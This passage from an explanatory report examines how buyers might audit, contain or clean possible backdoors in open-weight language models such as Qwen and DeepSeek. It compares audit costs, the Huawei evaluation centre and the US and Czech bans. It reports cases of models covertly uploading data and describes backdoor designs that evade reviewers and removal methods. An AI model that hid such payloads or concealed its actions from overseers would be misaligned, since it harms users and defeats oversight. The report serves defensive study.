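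The repeat therefore costs about 175 times as much as the whole testing budget. The auditor would also have to check the later training, including the practice tasks that may explain Qwen's upload.

A partial repeat is cheaper. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include it among the ways one country could check another's claims about how it trained a model. Their study is a working paper from the think tank RAND and had not been peer reviewed. Suppose the developer saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. Repeating one interval between checkpoints then costs about $19,000. If the developer tampered with one interval and the auditor repeats *m* of them at random, the chance of catching it is

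$$
P(\text{caught})=\frac{m}{1000}
$$

Repeating 50 randomly chosen training intervals costs $950,000 and gives a 5% chance of catching a developer who falsified only one. A 95% chance requires repeating 950 intervals, which is almost the whole training run. Random checks work well against a developer who lied about much of the training, but Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor, and a developer might fit that many into one interval.

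The auditor also has to decide how closely a repeat of the training must match the developer's checkpoint. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and the small rounding differences build up during training, so even an honest repeat may not reproduce a checkpoint exactly. The standard has to allow some difference to avoid rejecting honest developers, but allowing too much could let a small alteration through. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of detecting code and data designed to fool a partial repeat.

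A perfect match shows only that the records are genuine. If the developer put poisoned documents in the recorded data, repeating the training will reproduce the backdoor, so someone also has to examine the data. At an assumed $0.10 per million tokens, having a small language model read 36 trillion tokens once costs $3.6 million. One reading might not be enough, since in Banerjee and Aarne's example an AI reviewer missed poisoned text even though it had a description of the attack.

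### What developers disclose

A buyer can rarely begin this work, because developers don't share most of the material it requires. The *Alibaba Transparency Report* from CRFM, Stanford's research centre for large AI models, scores what Alibaba has disclosed about Qwen3. The first 16 indicators concern training data, and Alibaba earned a point on three of them by disclosing the amount of data, which models generated the synthetic part, and why.

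Alibaba did not name the public datasets it used, its web crawler or the companies that licensed data to it. It described its data processing only in general terms, which earned no points. The researchers found signs outside Alibaba's documentation of a licensing deal with China Media Group, the state broadcaster.

Even a perfect score on the index would be far from ground-truth verification, because the index awards points for statements, such as a list of the five largest data sources. An auditor needs the data itself and some proof that the developer used it.

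Alibaba disclosed that it used several earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3. This makes verification harder, because an auditor who wanted to know why a strange pattern appeared in that text would need to examine the models that generated it, and then the data used to train those models.

Companies outside China are secretive too. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders can see little of how leading developers build, test and safeguard their models. Most outside assessments rely on publicly available information and products. When developers give assessors more access, it is usually under individually negotiated contracts, and the developers can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish.

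### What changes when the developer is foreign

A court or regulator can order a company in its own country to produce training records and can punish the company for destroying them, but it has no such power over a company's offices and data centres abroad. The developer's government may also forbid it to hand over the records. An outside inspection there therefore depends on the consent of the developer, and perhaps of its government.

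For an ordinary customer, the practical difference is smaller. A bank that uses an American company's closed model over the internet can't normally demand the training data or visit the data centre either. It would need a contract granting those rights, or a lawsuit or official investigation that forced the company to disclose the records. Because the bank sees only the model's outputs, it also has less technical evidence than someone who has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, and the company could change the model without the bank noticing.

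A customer of a domestic company has better recourse if something goes wrong, because it has a contract and can sue in a familiar court, although the contract may limit what it can recover. Someone who downloads free weights usually has only a licence that disclaims liability, and a judgment against a foreign developer may be hard to enforce.

Domestic law also makes planting a backdoor riskier at a company in the buyer's country. An employee who does so could be prosecuted there, and a colleague who finds out can report it to authorities with the power to search the company. However, this doesn't make a backdoor easier to find in the finished model.

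Any government can pressure a developer within its reach, and may be able to stop the developer from telling customers. The risk to a buyer depends on whether the buyer's interests conflict with that government's. An American defence contractor has good reason to worry more about Beijing than about Washington. A Brazilian hospital choosing between a Chinese and an American model depends on a foreign developer and a foreign government either way, so it may reasonably prefer the model whose weights it can inspect.

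### The Huawei centre

In 2010 the UK government obtained a kind of access that buyers of foreign models lack. Huawei, a Chinese company, was supplying equipment for British telephone and internet networks, and the government wanted assurance that this did not endanger national security. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that November. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, oversaw the technical work. From 2014 a board chaired by a GCHQ official reported on the centre each year.

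Huawei owned its evaluation centre and paid all the centre's costs, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*. A government review had concluded that the centre was the best way to guarantee complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee in 2020 that the centre was legally part of Huawei to protect the company's intellectual property, Verdict reported. He said the UK had no equivalent for the European suppliers Ericsson and Nokia because Huawei posed a heightened risk.

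The centre grew quickly, but the board did not become more confident in Huawei's products:

| Year | Staff | Evaluations completed | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 | 5 of single products, 4 of products in a network | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 of single products, 3 of products in a network | Only limited assurance |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 of single products, 5 of products in a network | No overall improvement in product quality |

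The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) puts the centre's 2018 budget at 160% of the previous year's, partly because of the cost of moving to a new building, but doesn't give the amount in pounds. Huawei transferred the centre to a separate company in 2020. The company's Companies House filing history, *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, lists full accounts for 2020, 2021 and 2022, which are the obvious place to look for a figure in pounds.

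If the centre's 38 staff each worked 1,600 hours in 2018, each evaluation took roughly 1,450 hours, thirty times what the British blue team spent on each AI model. This overestimates the time per evaluation because the staff also built tools, helped Huawei with repairs and moved offices. At the $150 an hour assumed above, the year's work would cost about $9 million.

The centre could not easily hire more people when it had more work. Recruits had to be UK nationals who could find security flaws, and they needed the same level of clearance as intelligence officers, which typically took six months to get. Some resigned when they saw the security questionnaire. Staff could do their core work only in the secure building, so they had less time for it during the 2020 lockdowns.

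In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the centre's oversight board judged that the arrangements had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security. A year later, in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the board could offer only limited assurance. One reason, Computer Weekly reported, was that nobody could trace the source code the centre examined to the programs running in British networks.

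Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the program that the equipment runs. If the centre compiled Huawei's source code itself and got an equivalent program, it would know that it had examined the right code. Huawei supplied four products for this test. The centre rebuilt one, but British operators couldn't use that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their equipment.

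The centre investigated the problem and found that Huawei kept poor records of its work. The computers that built the programs contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some tools could produce different results from the same code. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that rebuilding Huawei's products was impractical at any useful scale until the company changed its methods. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years on these changes, but the board had not seen a detailed plan.

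According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, Huawei had supplied eight product builds by the end of 2020 that met the government's standard for linking source code to equipment. Getting that far took ten years, even though Huawei cooperated and paid for the work.

The board also needed more than the link to the source code. It had pointed out in 2019 that such a link does not show whether the code is secure. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises on computer security, attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. Years of access therefore produced a useful list of flaws and an opinion about intent, but no guarantee that the equipment was free of backdoors.

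In 2020 the United States tightened its trade sanctions on Huawei. British officials feared that they would no longer be able to provide sufficient assurance about some products, and advised operators to stop buying them. The centre was also transferred to a separate company in response to the sanctions, because Huawei's British subsidiary was on the American list.

An equivalent centre for AI models would face a harder task. It would have training data and code in place of source code, and weights in place of the finished program. On a well-run project, an engineer can rebuild a program from its source code cheaply, but retraining a large model costs millions of dollars. Training data also doesn't specify behaviour the way source code does. Huawei cooperated because it wanted to keep selling to British operators, whereas a developer that gives its weights away has much less to lose if a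 foreign user stops downloading them.

### Ways to lower the cost

Sharing an audit is the simplest way to save money. If 100 organisations split the $108,000 budget, each pays about $1,080 and can use a checksum to confirm that it has the file the auditors tested. The Huawei centre ran shared audits, and its 2018 evaluations covered five British operators. The operators, the centre and the government set its priorities together so that no single operator could dominate the work. However, a shared audit is likely to miss a trigger aimed at one organisation, such as a name that appears only in its code. Each buyer would still have to test the model on its own work and check its fine-tunes.

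Automated auditors could reduce the largest item in the budget. An agent that correctly dismissed nine out of ten false alarms would cut the cost of checking them from about $65,000 to $6,500. It would also have to recognise the one genuine alarm, and a backdoored model might make a harmful command look like part of the task.

Automated searches for hidden behaviour are also cheap to run. Sheshadri and colleagues let their agent write 25,000 tokens per audit, so at an assumed $10 per million tokens, the output for 1,000 audits costs $250. But each audit ends with ten guesses that an expert has to test, and if the model is clean, all of them are wrong. If 200 different guesses remain after the buyer removes duplicates, and each takes an hour to test at $150 an hour, the checking costs $30,000.

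Trustworthy training records would help most in establishing what went into a model, but a developer has to start collecting them before training begins. The developer could publish a checksum of each checkpoint and each batch of data during training, which would make it much harder to falsify the training history later. The checksums would not reveal the data, so the developer could wait until an audit to disclose it. Buyers of existing models have no comparable protection if the developer kept no such records.

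Baker and colleagues describe systems that would go further. AI chips could log their own work, or separate devices could record the data passing between chips and the power they use. Auditors would then repeat parts of the training on a small set of computers that both sides trust, without taking the model or data away. The researchers designed these systems for agreements between countries on training runs that use thousands of chips for months, the scale at which developers train the largest models. They expect that, without much more research, a determined government could get around these systems. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about the backdoor and how loyal they are.

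Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors who would see a model's internals, its training process and the developer's records, and would interview staff. To protect trade secrets, the developer could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises. Buyers would read only the auditors' conclusions, and many buyers could rely on the same audit.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives the auditor more access and relies less on trust in the company. Only the highest level would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the researchers say the top two levels are not yet feasible. This is a serious limitation for a buyer who fears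 a deliberate backdoor, because a developer that planted one would also have reason to deceive the auditor.

Auditors also need to be independent of the company that pays them. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked the Huawei centre every year and found no major concerns in 2015. But the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that year that Huawei's British management had been setting the annual bonuses of the centre's staff, without review by the centre's own managers. The board rated the risk as low and had the centre's managers review future bonuses. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to look urgently for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

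They also recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. A large government contract could give a developer a reason to open its records, much as access to the British market did for Huawei. A small company that downloads the weights for free can't offer a developer anything comparable.

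## What organisations do when absence cannot be shown

An organisation that cannot get the developer's records still has to decide whether to use the model. It can refuse models from certain developers, or accept one and limit the damage a backdoor could do. It can also try to remove any backdoor without first finding it. Before choosing, it can run a series of checks to catch problems that are easier to detect.

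### The order of the checks

The buyer should first confirm the file's origin, because otherwise the later work may apply to the wrong file. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and a checksum published next to it. A digital signature is stronger protection because the attacker would also need the developer's private key.

The malware scan has to come before anyone loads the model, because some file formats, such as pickle, a common Python format for saving data, can run code when a program opens them. Safetensors, a format designed for model weights, stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Some models also come with separate code files, which the buyer should read or refuse to run. According to War on the Rocks, by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had found more than 352,000 suspicious, though not necessarily malicious,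 files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

The buyer can then run the model in a sealed environment on copies of the buyer's past work, with the tools the model will have once deployed. The test should record every command, because the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built uploaded data without ever mentioning it in their replies. The test should also include plausible triggers, such as the organisation's name or a future date on the system clock.

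Next, the buyer should run a short behavioural test, because strange output may reveal a payload, which some trigger searches need as a starting point. The buyer then scans the weights and tries any candidate triggers from the scan on the running model. Long behavioural tests can wait until after the scan because, in the budget above, the scan cost far less than checking the alarms from 300,000 actions.

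If these checks find nothing, it makes more sense for the organisation to approve the model for a particular use than to declare it safe. A model might be acceptable for summarising public documents but not for writing software that controls a power station. The approval should name the exact model file, the tools the model may use and the person who accepted the remaining risk.

If the weights change, the buyer has to repeat the checks, starting with the checksum. If only the tools or instructions change, the weight scan results are still valid but the behavioural test results are not, because an agent that was harmless without network access may behave differently with it.

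### What official guidance asks for

Governments recommend most of these steps but say little about how to find a trigger. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in Britain and elsewhere, advises organisations to inspect imported models in a separate secure area before using them. It also recommends using scanners made for AI models, "if and when available", to detect malicious code rather than backdoors in the weights.

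The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developed with the National Cyber Security Centre, covers models whose history is unclear. Under the code, an organisation that adopts a poorly documented model should record why it did so, assess the risk and put other protections in place. It should also rerun evaluations on released models it intends to use, and developers should treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests. The code is voluntary, and an organisation could follow these provisions without trying to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger.

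NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies the ways attackers poison models and surveys research on detecting backdoors and repairing affected models, but it sets no test that a model must pass. It suggests, among other things, treating the model as an untrusted part of the system and designing the rest of the system accordingly. This is sensible given the state of the research, and it shifts most of the work from inspecting the model to restricting what it can do.

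### Limiting what a backdoor could do

Containment works even when the cause of a model's behaviour is unknown. If a computer cannot reach the internet, an upload fails whether a backdoor, an outside attacker or a training artefact caused it. Cohere's sandbox stopped Qwen's upload in this way, although nobody knew why the model had attempted it.

Blocking every outbound connection is simplest for a model that only reads and writes documents. A coding agent often needs to download software, so the organisation has to approve some addresses and block the rest. Data can still leave through an approved site that accepts uploads, as code-sharing sites do. A request to look up an internet address can also carry data in the name being looked up. Even a chatbot with no network access could put stolen text into the address of an image in its reply, and the user's browser would send that text if it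 loaded the image automatically.

Narrow permissions limit what the model can reach. In a simulation NIST ran to test how easily an attacker could hijack DeepSeek's agents, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. An agent with no email account, no permission to install software and no access to stored passwords could not have done these things. But people deploy agents so that they can act on email, files and software. A company can reduce this conflict by giving an agent access to one project at a time, with credentials that expire when the job ends.

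The effect of each measure depends on the payload:

| Measure | If the model uploads passwords | If it writes insecure code | If it approves the wrong loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking outbound connections | Stops it, unless an approved route can carry the data | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow permissions | Limits which passwords it can reach | Can keep the code out of live systems until someone approves it | Can restrict the model to recommendations |
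| Logging | Helps show what happened | Helps trace which code the model wrote | Lets an auditor review past decisions |
| Human review | Works only if someone approves each command first | Catches flaws the reviewer recognises | Works best if the reviewer decides without seeing the model's answer |

Code review is particularly important because sandboxing a model doesn't stop a security flaw in its code from ending up in a finished product. If review had caught 80% of the flawed programs in CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, 3.8% of the programs written for ordinary prompts would still have been flawed, as would 5.4% of those written for Tibet. Review would greatly reduce the number of flaws, but programs for Tibet would still be more likely to be flawed than others.

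A person planting a backdoor could also choose flaws that reviewers tend to miss, such as a slightly predictable way of generating passwords. Careful review is slow. Booz Allen's trials produced about 460,000 lines of code, and reading them all at an assumed 300 lines an hour would take more than 1,500 hours and cost about $230,000 at the $150 an hour used in the audit budget. An organisation will probably have to check most of its code with automated tools and reserve human review for the parts that handle logins, encryption and access to data.

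### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

Some researchers have tried to remove unknown backdoors instead of containing them. Standard safety training did not reliably remove backdoors in the sleeper-agents experiment, so newer methods target features that backdoors are likely to share.

*Lethe* (2025) dilutes the backdoor. The method trains a clean model on a small dataset and merges it with the suspect. In the simplest kind of merging, each new weight is an average of the two old ones:

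$$
\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{clean}}
$$

The number α sets how much of the clean model to use. Ordinary abilities should mostly survive because both models have them, while the backdoor should weaken because only one model has it. *Lethe* also adds harmless, relevant text to the prompt to draw the model's attention away from a trigger. The researchers tested the method on five language models and eight types of attack, and report that it cut the trigger's success rate by up to 98% while preserving the models' usefulness.

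That is the best result, not the average, and an attacker can try more than once. If a trigger still works on 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, 35 attempts give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The extra text also makes every request longer. Simple averaging requires two models with weights of the same shape, normally from the same family, so a buyer who distrusts a foreign base model may have trouble finding a clean model to average it with.

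Another approach is to plant a second backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that a known backdoor, added to a model that already has an unknown one, tends to produce similar internal representations. The researchers add known triggers, then train the model to answer normally when they appear, which also weakens the unknown backdoor. They report that the average success rate of the attacks fell to about 4%, with little loss of ordinary performance. The method depends on the two backdoors being similar enough that training against one affects the other. An attacker who knows the method could try to design a backdoor with different internal representations from the planted one.

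Pruning removes parts of the network. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed an early version in *Fine-Pruning* (2018), for networks that recognise images and speech. They switched off neurons (the network's computing units) that stayed inactive on clean inputs, because they thought some of them served only the backdoor, and then retrained the network on clean data. In some cases the trigger stopped working completely and accuracy on clean inputs fell by only 0.4%. They also showed that an attacker could defeat pruning without retraining by building the backdoor into neurons that the network needs for normal inputs. In a language model, inactive neurons may also be needed for something the test data did not cover, such as a rarely used language.

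As with fine-tuning, a buyer who does not know the trigger cannot check whether any of these methods worked. Cleaning also changes the model file, so it no longer matches the developer's checksum and the buyer has to repeat its own tests.

Distillation replaces the model with a new one trained on its answers. In CTGT's test, DeepSeek's censorship did not carry over to a smaller model trained this way, which suggests that a buyer might keep a model's abilities without its hidden behaviour. There is reason to expect the same for backdoors, because if no question used in the distillation contains the trigger, the new model's training data should contain few or no examples of the payload.

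But a backdoor could still survive distillation. The questions might contain the trigger by chance, particularly if the trigger is a topic or a date. The suspect model might also produce its payload without the trigger, as Pallakonda and colleagues' agents sometimes did at a high temperature, and the buyer would then be training on poisoned data.

Hidden traits can pass through data that seems unrelated. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also developed a preference for owls. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model, but generally not when their base models differed. A buyer who distils a suspect model would therefore do better to start from another developer's base model, which would need its own checks.

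### The US order against DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies. It published the order in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on October 20, 2026, but the order had already been in force for months. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the notice at length, gives the original release date printed on the order as July 24. MeriTalk reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it that day. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives a different date, June 26.

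A US order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove any they already have. They must also remove other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover the agencies' national security systems or their systems for handling the most sensitive intelligence. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued separate orders. These define the banned products more narrowly and give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

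The order does reach private companies that work for the government. The law firm Wiley explains in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) that many contractors to civilian agencies must now make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied DeepSeek products or used them in government work. They must report anything they find within three business days. The inquiry may be difficult when a supplier has built a tool on a fine-tuned DeepSeek model and sells it under another name. A ban based on origin therefore creates its own verification problem, although asking a supplier which model it uses is much easier than finding a backdoor's trigger.

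An agency can ask for an exemption, a partial waiver or more time, and CISA reviews each request. According to ExecutiveGov, the request must, among other things, name the product, give the reason for keeping it and explain how the agency plans to reduce the risk. Agencies have 60 days from the order's issuance to apply. The notice doesn't specify how to count the period, according to Bot Mutiny, but if it began on July 24, four weeks before the notice appeared, the deadline would be September 22. Until agencies finish removing DeepSeek's products, DHS encourages them to monitor network traffic, improve their logs and watch for unusual activity. The secretary must review the order every year.

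DHS's stated grounds mostly concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has broad powers to access private companies' systems. DeepSeek's own service collects personal information from account holders, and prompts from government staff could give Chinese intelligence useful information. MeriTalk reports that DHS also warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful answers.

Only one of the reported grounds is close to a concern about backdoors. DHS wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and cited research finding critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws are a good reason to avoid the app, but they are not evidence about the model's weights. An agency that ran downloaded weights on its own isolated server would neither use the app nor send prompts to China.

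The word "backdoor" has caused similar confusion elsewhere. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* refers to an apparent hidden backdoor in DeepSeek's code with direct links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. That description fits what the security company Feroot found in February 2025 in code on the login page of DeepSeek's website. Such code could put people who log in there at risk, but it is not part of the downloadable weights.

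DHS did not need to demonstrate a backdoor because it acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows the government to exclude a product over the risk that someone may tamper with it or use it to extract data. The law is not confined to Chinese companies or AI. The first public order under it, issued in September 2025, was against the software company Acronis (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). DHS also reviewed evidence from the council that recommended the DeepSeek order, some of which may be secret. The published grounds support caution about DeepSeek's online service much better than a conclusion about its model weights.

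### A ban on the service but not the weights

In July 2025 the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state administration after NÚKIB, the national cyber security agency, warned about the dangers of data reaching China. The warning covers DeepSeek's apps, websites and API. It exempts DeepSeek's open models if they are available for inspection and run locally, without contact with the company's servers.

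This rule fits its stated reason better than the American one does, because running the weights locally stops the ordinary flow of data to DeepSeek. It does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, which reading the model's published code would not reveal. A Czech agency that gave such a model internet access would need to block destinations besides DeepSeek's servers, since an upload could go to any server an attacker had rented.

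The Korea Times reports that South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries also blocked access to the online service on government computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks.

### The case for exclusion and the case against it

The main argument for exclusion is that an audit cannot provide the assurance that sensitive work requires. A ban is also cheaper to administer than repeated audits and does not depend on every office configuring its network correctly. According to War on the Rocks, organisations that build on Chinese base models without independent verification inherit any weaknesses or deliberate backdoors in them. This is true of any developer's base model.

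A rough way to compare the options is to exclude a model when

$$
p\times L>V
$$

where *p* is the probability that a backdoor will harm the buyer, *L* is the loss if it does, and *V* is what the model is worth to the buyer beyond the best alternative. Suppose the model saves $100,000 a year and the buyer puts *p* at 0.5% a year. Exclusion makes sense if the loss would exceed $20 million. If containment cuts the possible loss by 90%, the threshold rises to $200 million, though the buyer must subtract the cost of containment from the saving. A defence ministry might well exceed either figure, and a firm that summarises public reports probably would not.

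Nobody knows *p*, which is the weak point of any such calculation. An organisation with secrets that a foreign government wants should assume a higher *p*, and it often has more to lose.

One argument against exclusion is that a ban on one company covers little. CyberScoop notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer named in the order, although officials have also worried about Alibaba and Moonshot. The order would therefore not require an agency to remove Alibaba's Qwen model that attempted an upload in Cohere's test. CyberScoop adds that some of the order's privacy concerns could also apply to American models. A ban on all Chinese models, which Booz Allen recommended for the government's own systems, would cover Alibaba and Moonshot but would still miss a backdoor that an outsider had planted in an American model through poisoned web text.

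If an agency replaces an excluded model's downloaded weights with an American company's closed service, the new model may also be harder to inspect. The agency would then have to send its data to an outside company again. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has tried to reduce that risk by contract. Since October 19, 2026, GSA rules have barred contractors from selling government data or training language models on it, according to ExecutiveGov. An open-weight model from a more trusted developer would avoid much of this trade-off, if it works well enough.

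The cost of excluding a free model is hard to judge, because the buyer would still have to pay for the computing to run it. NIST found in its September 2025 evaluation that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Those models are now old, and the comparison matters less to an organisation that already owns suitable hardware. For others, the main value of open weights is the freedom to adapt them. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a version of its model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen3. A ban on Chinese models would have forced it to start from another developer's weights or train its own from scratch.
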